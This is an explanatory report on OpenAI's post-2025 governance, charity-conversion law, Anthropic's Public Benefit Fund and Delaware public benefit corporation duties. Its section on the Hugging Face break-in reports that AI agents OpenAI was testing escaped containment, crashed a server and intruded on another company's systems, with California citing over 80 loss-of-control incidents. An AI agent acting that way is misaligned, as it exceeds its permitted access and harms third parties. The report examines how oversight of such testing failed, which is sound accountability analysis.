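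The rule bars directors from basing a decision on commercial motives, but it doesn't dictate what they decide. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a model quickly would serve humanity, by speeding up medical research or by keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival. A judge would have trouble telling that belief from a commercial motive, particularly because courts usually defer to the good-faith decisions of charity directors, as they do to those of company directors.

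It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Releasing a dangerous model surely counts, but *Not For Private Gain* faults the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with the mission. In decisions the rule does not cover, directors must again balance the mission against profit.

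The memorandum also requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The promise would be hard to enforce. The PBC's corporate charter does not contain it, and Not For Private Gain found little public sign of how OpenAI now regards it.

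### The committee that can halt a release

The memorandum requires the SSC to remain a committee of the Foundation's board. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all of its meetings and receives the same information as its members. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

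The committee's authority extends beyond releases. Under the memorandum, it was to get an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security, set out in a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI had to give Bonta's office the contract, but it has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether staff need the committee's consent for, say, a risky experiment on an unreleased model.

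The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" of models twice. He added that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony was under oath, so it is stronger evidence than a press release. It shows that the committee has at least slowed some releases. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long, or how much the delays hurt the company's business. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept. There is also no public case in which the committee permanently blocked a model that managers wanted to release.

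The committee may also lack the staff to check what the company tells it. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive. It is rich, though, having become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

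The PBC must provide, free of charge, the staff and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A staff shortage would be hard to blame on the company alone, because the Foundation has the right to insist on more. But most of the directors who would have to insist also sit on the company's board.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in testimony whether the Foundation had its own staff for safety research. He replied that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the Foundation a grantmaking organisation. Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. The question was about research, so Taylor may have been describing only who does the technical work. His earlier *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) introduced the Foundation's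 plans by restating the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The memorandum's safety clauses should have made this kind of failure less likely, so the weeks before the attack are a useful test of the Foundation's oversight.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. On June 27 its staff linked suspicious activity to them but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain, which draws on the company's technical report. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion.

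The public does not know whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warning signs, or whether the committee had any say in restarting the tests. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation. Kolter had still not commented publicly on the incidents when Christiano joined in September, according to a TechCrunch story relayed in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

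The committee's power to halt a release was no help, because the models had not been released. But its broader authority covers the company's safety practices in "model development", so it could have asked how OpenAI was containing its tests. Either staff did not report the warning signs, and the committee lacked information it needed, or they did, and the committee failed to act or judged the risk acceptable. The second would reflect worse on the Foundation, but either would mean that its oversight did not work when it was needed.

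Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn investigators in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that treating the agents as the culprits draws attention away from managers' decisions. Their warning also applies to the Foundation. Its directors could not have predicted each action the agents took, but they could have required the company to report any escape and pause testing after it.

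Afterwards, in August, OpenAI paused some training and testing of a new model, Astra, as it approached the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. OpenAI also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain notes that the company had not updated this policy since April 2025, so the policy did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release. No public record shows whether the SSC asked for the pause or the revision.

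### A critic joins the board

Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI models on people's judgments. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and later for the US government's AI standards centre. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the SSC and attend the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, estimates he called subjective. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members of its Safety and Security Committee took the problem.

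His appointment gives the committee a technical expert who has publicly expressed alarm and has no seat on the company's board, so ignoring him would be awkward. But he has only one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. Kolter and Christiano are the only members of that board who are not also directors of the PBC, so anyone else on the SSC must be a PBC director.

Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC does not yet meet that standard, because almost everything the public knows about its decisions comes from a few answers given in court.

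### What OpenAI has said and disclosed

OpenAI rejects the view that it neglects safety. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company's visible incidents did not show that it was failing to train safe models. The company also said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. These replies concern engineering and do not address the critics' questions about what the Foundation's directors knew and did.

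An annual report could answer these questions. The memorandum requires the PBC to publish one at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain how the SSC had exercised its powers, what staff it had and how it had learned of safety incidents. The first anniversary of the recapitalization was in late October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the report by early December.

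The attorneys general probably know more than the public. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations and progress. But the clause on meetings does not mention the SSC, and neither side has disclosed what they discuss. The memorandum lets the office hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control. The office would need other money to hire experts to check the company's safety work.

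### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, an early donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's mission himself by suing its leaders in federal court. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The case therefore left open whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. In any appeal, Musk would have to overcome the time limit before a court could consider it.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a charity changes gradually. The period for suing often starts when the plaintiff knows, or should know, about the alleged wrong. A donor who waits to see whether a new structure will harm the mission may miss the deadline before the harm is obvious.

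Musk also could not easily get the state to support his case. He had named California Attorney General Bonta in the lawsuit, but Bonta asked to be dismissed from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Bonta relied partly on the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution, which generally protects states from being sued in federal court. An attorney general can decide whether and when to enforce a charity's duties, and a dissatisfied donor has little power to force that decision.

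The lawsuit was still useful to the public. Without it, Kolter and Taylor would not have testified, and there would be no public evidence that the SSC had ever delayed a model.

### California sues OpenAI

Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses them of testing models they knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about their precautions. OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

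The first page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta did not bring the case as a charity enforcement action, and he could use both laws against a developer with no charity, public mission or special corporate form.

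These laws probably gave the California Attorney General an easier case. To win under charity law, he would have to show what the Foundation's directors knew and that they had failed in their duties, which is difficult when most of the SSC's work is confidential. Under the laws he chose, he can concentrate on what OpenAI did and told the public. He can still use charity law later because he reserved all rights in the memorandum.

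Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a judge counted only the 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe up to $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting every misled customer could make the total much larger. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money meant for charity, so court orders about how OpenAI tests its models would be more useful than a fine.

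The dispute over information may be better evidence of how the memorandum works. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No judge has tested that accusation yet. If it is true, a year of promised meetings and "timely information" did not give him what he needed, and he had to rely on powers he holds over any company in California.

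## What happens to a charity's share of the money under profit caps and conversions?

Until October 2025, OpenAI's charity was entitled to all profit left after investors and employees had been paid up to a fixed limit. In that month's recapitalization, the charity exchanged that right, and some of its control, for about a quarter of the company's shares and a chance of receiving more. American states have a body of law for judging such exchanges, which they developed mainly for hospitals and health insurers.

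### How the capped return worked

In 2019, OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited partnership managed by the charity, with investors and employees holding claims on its profits. OpenAI (2019) said it would negotiate a cap on returns with each partner in advance. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples later, as the risk fell. Any returns above the caps would go to the charity.

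A cap of 100 times the original investment is high. As TechCrunch noted at the time, an investor who put in $10 million would reach it only after receiving $1 billion. Some critics thought the structure was "limited" in name only. The first round included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who then sat on OpenAI's board. Microsoft did not invest in that round, according to Fortune (2019), and OpenAI said later investors would have different caps.

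The order of payment is less certain. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a page on an investor research site, puts the earliest investors and employees first, then Microsoft, and the charity last. The charity's last place follows from OpenAI's own description, because there could be no excess until the others had received their maximum.

The caps may also have started to rise. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the caps would increase by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 600 times after ten years. The charity would then receive an excess only if OpenAI's profits grew faster than the caps.

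### A worked example

Let V be all the money OpenAI eventually distributes, and let C be the most that investors and employees could receive in total under their caps. The charity has a right to any excess over C, so it receives nothing if V is less than C and V − C if V is greater. A stockholder with 26% of the shares receives 0.26V, whatever the value of V.

The two arrangements pay the charity the same amount when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74, which is about 1.35 times C. OpenAI has never disclosed C, so the table uses $500 billion as an illustration.

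| Total distributed (V) | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The charity gets more from ordinary shares if OpenAI is a moderate success, but much more from the caps if it becomes the most profitable company in history. The charity's old right under the caps therefore resembled a call option, a contract that pays only if a price rises above a set level but can be valuable even when it will probably pay nothing. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of distributing $300 billion and a 10% chance of distributing $10 trillion, the charity would probably get nothing under the caps, but its average payout would be $950 billion, compared with about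 $330 billion from the shares.

The example leaves out the effect of new investment. Whenever OpenAI issues new shares, the Foundation's percentage falls. If new investors came to own a fifth of the company, the Foundation's 26% would become 20.8%. Under the old structure, new investors would have brought new caps, so C would have risen too. The example also leaves out the warrant, a right to extra shares that the Foundation received in the recapitalization, and the small ordinary stake that the charity reportedly held beforehand.

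The Foundation can sell its shares as soon as it finds a buyer and the terms allow it, while profits above the cap might have taken decades to arrive. A charity that expects AI to transform the economy within a few years has good reason to want the money early.

### Would a cap make a company more careful?

An investor who has reached a profit cap has no financial reason to push for more profit, but until then has the same incentives as any other stockholder. With a cap of 100 times their investment, early investors could push for fast growth for many years before the cap affected them. A cap that high mainly determines how the gains from an extraordinary success are divided, much like the windfall clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of any extreme profits.

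Other terms in OpenAI's 2019 documents had more to do with conduct than the profit cap did. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial interest in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on payouts or other decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These terms could have kept managers from rushing a product even without a cap, which a low cap alone would not have done.

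Britain's community interest company, which Parliament created in 2004 for businesses serving a community, has a stricter limit. If it issues shares to private investors, it can pay out at most 35% of its distributable profits as dividends. The rest must stay in the business or go to the community, and an "asset lock" stops the owners from taking the company's property when they sell or close it. A public regulator oversees these companies.

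The British limit applies from the first pound of profit. On distributable profits of £1 million, private investors can receive no more than £350,000, whereas OpenAI's investors could have taken everything until they reached their caps. The limit reduces the reward for extra profit, but it also makes shares hard to sell. Britain also used to limit the dividend on each share, but dropped that rule in 2014 to attract more investment. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing could hardly raise it on these terms. Neither the dividend limit nor OpenAI's cap sets a standard for how carefully directors must test a product.

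### What the law requires when a charity gives up a business

In a conversion, a charity's business passes into for-profit ownership through a sale, merger or restructuring. In each case, the law is meant to stop private owners from getting charitable property for less than it is worth.

The charity must receive fair value, usually the price a willing, well-informed buyer would pay. Managers cannot be trusted to set this price alone, because they may own shares in the new company or earn bonuses when the deal closes. Reviewers therefore look for an independent appraisal, competing bids or both.

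Fair value includes any control the charity gives up. Buyers usually pay more per share for a whole company than for a few shares, a difference called a control premium, because owning the whole company lets them replace the managers and change the strategy. Musk, for instance, paid 38% more for Twitter's shares than their market price just before he disclosed his stake. If a charity controls a business but owns little of its stock, that control may be its most valuable asset.

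Even when the price is good, a charity's directors must also show that the deal serves the charity's purpose. In 1999 a New York judge refused to let Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital sell its buildings for about $41 million. The board wanted to close the specialist hospital and spend the money on clinics. The judge found that the board had decided to sell before it looked for a new purpose.

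Because the proceeds must stay in charitable use, in many health conversions they went to a new grant-making foundation, independent of the company.

State officials enforce these rules, but their powers vary. In California a nonprofit hospital needs the attorney general's written consent before it sells to a for-profit buyer. Most other charities only have to give notice before disposing of substantially all their assets, and an attorney general who objects must go to court. An attorney general who does not object lets the deal proceed but does not certify that the price was fair.

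### Health insurers and hospitals

Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public in 1993. It argued that it owed nothing to charity because the parent was still a nonprofit and no conversion had taken place. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and the state's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, pressed it to pay. In 1996 the company converted, and two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received cash and stock worth about $3 billion.

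Four years earlier, the conversion of another California insurer, Health Net, produced an initial $300 million for the California Wellness Foundation. The sums in such cases depended heavily on whether an official was willing to challenge the company's account of what it owed. Blue Cross's obligation rose from zero to $3 billion, and no change in its business explains the increase.

The government itself can divert the money. When Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield converted in 2002, New York's legislature gave 95% of the insurer's value to the state, largely to pay for raises for health workers, and 5% to a foundation. Consumer groups sued, but the state's highest court upheld the statute in 2005.

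Some conversions failed. In 1996 a Michigan judge blocked a nonprofit hospital group in Lansing from putting its hospital into a joint venture with Columbia/HCA, a for-profit chain. The group would have kept a half share, but the judge held that it could not commit charitable assets to a for-profit business. This was an unusually strict reading, since other states allowed similar ventures.

In the best-known refusal, Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected a plan in March 2003 for CareFirst, a nonprofit Blue Cross insurer, to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.37 billion. After public hearings, he found that the board had run a flawed sale, had not secured fair value and had approved excessive payments to executives. He was also not convinced that CareFirst needed to become a for-profit company to compete. Maryland's legislature then made CareFirst's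 public duties stricter, and the insurer remained a nonprofit.

Health insurers were easier to value than OpenAI is, because they had years of steady earnings and similar companies traded on the stock market. Even so, the first offers were often far too low.

### What OpenAI's charity gave up and received

In the recapitalization, the charity gave up its right to profits above the caps and most of its control over the company's management. It also lost its reserved claim on AGI, the most valuable product OpenAI might develop. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had previously excluded AGI, so the charity could decide not to sell it. Not For Private Gain notes that this exclusion has ended.

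In return, the Foundation received 26% of the common stock, valued at about $130 billion, which implies that the company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, worth $135 billion, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. Other investors and employees held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also kept the power to appoint directors and its authority over safety.

The warrant will give the Foundation more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has called the extra equity "significant" but has not disclosed the number of shares. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a value of $5 trillion. However, OpenAI could reach that value without triggering the warrant, because selling new shares raises a company's total value even if the share price stays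 the same.

The charity's final 26% stake in OpenAI was much larger than the one under discussion in January 2025. The press reported that earlier stake as about $30 billion, which was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. The charity's ordinary stake before the restructuring was reportedly about 2%, but that did not include its right to profits above the caps, so comparing 2% with 26% makes the deal look better than it was.

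### Was 26% enough?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. According to Obsolete's summary of the argument, the control premium alone should have entitled the charity to between 20% and 40% of the new company, before counting any profits above the caps.

That range looks high if it comes from ordinary takeovers, because a buyer who pays 20–40% above the market price spends only 17–29% of the total on the premium. The charity also kept part of its control, and the part it gave up has no market price. But even a discounted premium would use up much of the 26%, leaving less to pay for the right to the excess.

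The value of the charity's right to profits above the caps depends on how likely one thinks enormous profits are. Obsolete uses estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, who put the worldwide value of AGI at between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion, to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. If the caps totalled $1 trillion, the charity would have received $29.9 trillion under the old structure. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added.

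These figures are too speculative to use in setting a price. A government would probably tax or regulate a company long before it took in that much. But OpenAI encouraged people to take such outcomes seriously. Altman once said the company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything humanity could ever reach, and that one group of investors should not have it all.

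Altman wrote in May 2025 that the profit caps had made sense when it seemed that one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Obsolete replies that if competition keeps profits modest, the caps will never bind, so investors would have had little reason to demand their removal. OpenAI's valuation supports this reply, since at $500 billion, an undiluted stake bought when the company was worth less than $5 billion would already have been worth more than 100 times the original investment on paper.

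OpenAI's better argument is that ordinary stock is simpler. If investors have different caps, their stakes are not interchangeable, which makes them hard to price and trade. Investors may have wanted ordinary stock for that reason even if they never expected to reach a cap. That would justify replacing the caps, but not doing so at a low price.

OpenAI also argued that it needed the change to raise money, telling California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance. According to Obsolete, $26.6 billion of investors' money depended on the restructuring. The economist Zingales, however, argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment did not really restrict OpenAI's fundraising, and that the real aim was to override the duty to benefit humanity.

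Each of them is partly right. OpenAI raised billions of dollars under the caps, so the caps did not prevent fundraising. But investors who set conditions on a later and much larger round could have walked away, and a charity entitled to the excess profits of a company short of money might have ended up with nothing. A fair price would reflect both that risk and the fact that OpenAI's own managers had negotiated the funding terms that created the pressure.

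The reported 20% annual increase in the caps, if accurate, also weakens the critics' case. In the worked example, C would grow from $500 billion to about $7.7 trillion over 15 years, and OpenAI would have to distribute more than $10.4 trillion before the old right was worth more than a 26% stake. But in that case, the charity had already lost much of its share when its directors agreed to the increases, and the recapitalization would have compensated it only for what remained.

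No court has decided whether the price was fair. Jennings took financial advice, and she and Bonta chose not to object. Obsolete argues that the law required OpenAI to show that the change would serve its mission better than the existing structure. It also argues that the decision was ultimately political, because both officials are elected and OpenAI is a very powerful organisation whose lobbyists have deep ties to California politics. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives discussed leaving the state. Altman said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave.

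Political pressure could have influenced the outcome without making the price wrong. The harder problem is that outsiders cannot check the price, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the details of the old caps nor the size of the warrant. Not For Private Gain therefore said it would be pleased if the stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of the charity's old rights, based on the projections OpenAI had shown investors. Otherwise, it said, the public had lost money that OpenAI had promised it.

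The coalition also worries that the warrant rewards speed. The Foundation would gain from a tenfold rise within 15 years, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay the products that might drive that rise. The old caps had a similar flaw, since the charity was paid only if OpenAI grew enormously, but they had no deadline.

### From shares to charitable spending

Not For Private Gain puts the value of the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026 and accepts that the new structure lets the charity spend money sooner. The Foundation has spent little so far. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1% of the stake. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and 5% of this stake would be about $10 billion. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to health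 and to protection against AI's risks, but it had set no timetable when it announced the commitment.

The Foundation could raise more money by selling shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that it could sell its whole 26% and still control the board, because its appointment rights come from a separate class of stock. Selling would also make its wealth less dependent on OpenAI's growth, easing the conflict between its financial interests and its safety role. But it would lose the votes that help it resist attempts by other stockholders to remove directors.

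### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic was never a charity, so it did not have to pay for charitable assets or satisfy an attorney general. It nevertheless announced in October 2026 that it would set aside 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, for a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI. The fund is not allowed to use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

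The fund held 846.8 million Class N shares, according to Anthropic's registration statement, as reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's publicly traded Class A shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Class N shares are not listed but carry the same economic rights, so at that price the fund's holding would be worth about $75 billion. Class N shares have almost no votes, so the fund gives nobody extra control of the company.

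Anthropic's board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the shares to the fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. When it announced the fund, Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline or the exact thresholds, which make a large difference. At ten times the baseline value, the company would have passed five steps if each meant a 50% rise over the previous one, and the fund could reach 15%. If each step meant a rise of half the original baseline, the company would have passed 18, and the fund could reach 41%.

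Like OpenAI's old caps, this formula gives the public a larger share as the company becomes more valuable, but it leaves the increase to the directors' discretion, which the caps did not. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes when combined with other pledges, including the founders' promises to give away most of their equity.

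Anthropic chose to make the fund a wholly owned limited liability company instead of a tax-exempt charity, and said this would let it switch between different forms of giving. This also keeps the money within Anthropic's corporate group until the fund gives it away. A separate charity would own its shares outright, and its directors would owe their loyalty to its purpose. Charity law does not automatically impose those duties on a company's subsidiary, and an attorney general would have a weaker basis to intervene if Anthropic changed its plans. Anthropic promised to publish more about the fund's governance rules, which will determine how firmly it has committed the money.

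The OpenAI Foundation's stake is several times larger in percentage terms than what Anthropic's stockholders are giving up, and it is much better protected. But the Foundation's stake compensated the public for rights it already had, while Anthropic's stockholders had no legal duty to give.

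## What does a public benefit corporation require of its directors?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors start with the same legal duty. They must weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders, but they decide how much weight each deserves. Under the PBC statute, only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty.

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The current statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, applies ordinary company law to PBCs except where it adds or changes a rule. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any good effect, or reduction in a bad effect, on people other than stockholders. The statute's examples range from medicine to religion.

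### The duty to balance

A PBC's board must balance three interests:

- the stockholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the specific public benefit in the charter

The statute does not rank these interests or give a formula for comparing them. At an AI developer, the people affected could include users, workers whose jobs a model automates, and victims of hackers who use the model. Unlike an ordinary company's directors, a PBC's directors may treat these people's welfare as an end in itself.

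A director satisfies the duty by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would ...". The last condition rules out only absurd decisions. A disinterested director has no personal stake that would compromise their judgment, but owning the company's shares does not normally count as one. A director whose shares would gain value from a rushed launch can therefore usually vote for it and still count as disinterested.

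Even directors who fail this test will rarely have to pay damages. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt them from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Failing to balance the three interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A judge could still order the company to stop or reverse what it was doing.

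### Who can enforce it

The statute expressly says that directors owe no duty to the people the company affects or to those who would gain from its public benefit. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could try to sue the developer for negligence, as it could any company, but it could not sue the directors for giving patients' safety too little weight.

Small stockholders cannot enforce the balance on their own either. To sue, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company trades on a national exchange, owning $2 million in shares is also enough. Open Casebook, an online source of law textbooks, points out that stockholders in an ordinary corporation need no minimum holding to bring a derivative suit.

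At Anthropic's closing price on November 20, $2 million would have bought about 22,500 shares, so a pension fund or a group of concerned investors could qualify to sue. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so plaintiffs would need 2% of the company, worth about $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation. The OpenAI Foundation holds far more than that, but it has little need to sue because it can replace the directors.

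At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a report on its public benefit and the people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results and an overall assessment. The board chooses the objectives and standards itself. The company does not have to publish the report or let an outsider check it, unless its charter or bylaws require that. OpenAI has to report publicly every year only because it agreed to do so in its memorandum with California.

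### Benefit corporations and B Corps

Many other states have a similar form called the benefit corporation, based on a model act that is stricter about reporting. "B Corp" is a private certification from the nonprofit B Lab, and a company can be a PBC without it.

| | Delaware PBC | Benefit corporation under the model act | Certified B Corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | A legal form | A legal form | A private label |
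| What must the company pursue? | A specific benefit of its choice, balanced against other interests | A positive effect on society and the environment as a whole | B Lab's social and environmental standards |
| Must it use an outside standard? | No | Yes | Yes, and B Lab checks the results |
| Must it report to the public? | No | Yes, normally every year | B Lab publishes a summary |
| What can happen if it falls short? | Larger stockholders can sue | Larger stockholders or a director can sue | B Lab can withdraw the label |

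The model act would give outsiders more information about an AI developer than Delaware's statute does, because it requires public reports. But a reporting duty has to be enforced, as xAI's missing reports in Nevada showed. The model act also gives outsiders no right to sue unless the company grants them one.

### The first court ruling

Courts gave directors of public benefit corporations almost no guidance for 13 years. The first ruling on their duties came in July 2026, in a dispute about money.

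MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in January 2025. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of the month. Two investment funds offered $20 million. They already owned about a quarter of MPower's shares and held nearly $109 million of its debt. The deal let them convert that debt into shares at $2.25 each, which would raise their stake to about 85%. Shares had been priced at $15.50 in MPower's previous funding round, in 2021.

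The board left the decision to three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and financial adviser and looked for a better offer. Holders of more than half the stock demanded a vote on the deal, but the directors approved it without one. Investors with nearly 30% of the stock sued.

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) dismissed the case and held that directors selling control of a PBC do not have the Revlon duty to get the best price, because that duty would conflict with their duty to balance. If Twitter had been a PBC, its board would have had a much stronger defence for rejecting Musk's offer. Cook thought a judge might still ask whether directors had struck a reasonable balance, but he did not decide this because the statute's own test already protected MPower's directors.

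Cook set a high bar for plaintiffs, who must allege specific facts showing that the test does not protect the directors. MPower's stockholders complained that the adviser had not searched hard enough for other investors, but this complaint concerned only their own financial interests. They later argued that the directors had not balanced anything, but they had no facts to support this and had not used their legal right to seek the company's records. Cook also equated the "sound judgment" condition with the rule against waste, which a board breaks only if the company gets nothing for what it gives up.

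The claim against the two funds also failed, because the directors had committed no breach that the funds could have aided. Investors who press a PBC's board for a decision they want therefore share some of the board's protection, though they may still be liable for their own conduct.

Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". They wrote for Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that worked on Anthropic's share sale. Glover and Korn (2026) warn in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* against reading too much into the ruling. The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors were independent and not grossly negligent, so a better-prepared complaint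 might succeed.

MPower's stockholders were defending the value of their own shares, so a case against a board that neglected its public benefit would be different. Cook indicated that directors should inform themselves about all three interests, but Glover and Korn read one passage as requiring plaintiffs to show a failure on each of the three. On that reading, a board that studied the finances carefully and ignored the public could still count as informed. A later judge may well reject that reading, because directors can hardly balance interests they know nothing about.

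### Whether to delay a risky model

Suppose an AI developer has finished a model that its staff think has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, perhaps by helping criminals disable power grids. The company would have to pay $50 billion of that, and outsiders would bear the rest. A three-month delay would let staff remove the danger but would cost stockholders $1 billion in profit.

On average, the delay would save the company $0.5 billion and outsiders $4.5 billion. Stockholders would therefore lose $0.5 billion overall, while society as a whole would gain $4 billion.

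A PBC's board can openly take the $4.5 billion into account, whereas an ordinary company's board would take a legal risk by admitting that it was delaying the model for the sake of outsiders. If the PBC's directors have no conflict of interest and have studied the test results and sales forecasts, a stockholder who sued over the lost profit would almost certainly lose.

But the same directors could lawfully release the model. They might doubt the staff's estimate or sincerely believe a quick release would do more good than harm. Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Directors who share that belief can treat a profitable launch as a service to the public. The release would not be corporate waste either, because the company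 would earn money from it.

Directors who launched a model without asking for its test results would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because their decision would not be informed. But stockholders would first have to discover that the board had not asked, and a court order might come too late to prevent the damage. The PBC statute therefore protects directors who act cautiously, but it does not require caution.

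### How OpenAI's rule differs from Anthropic's

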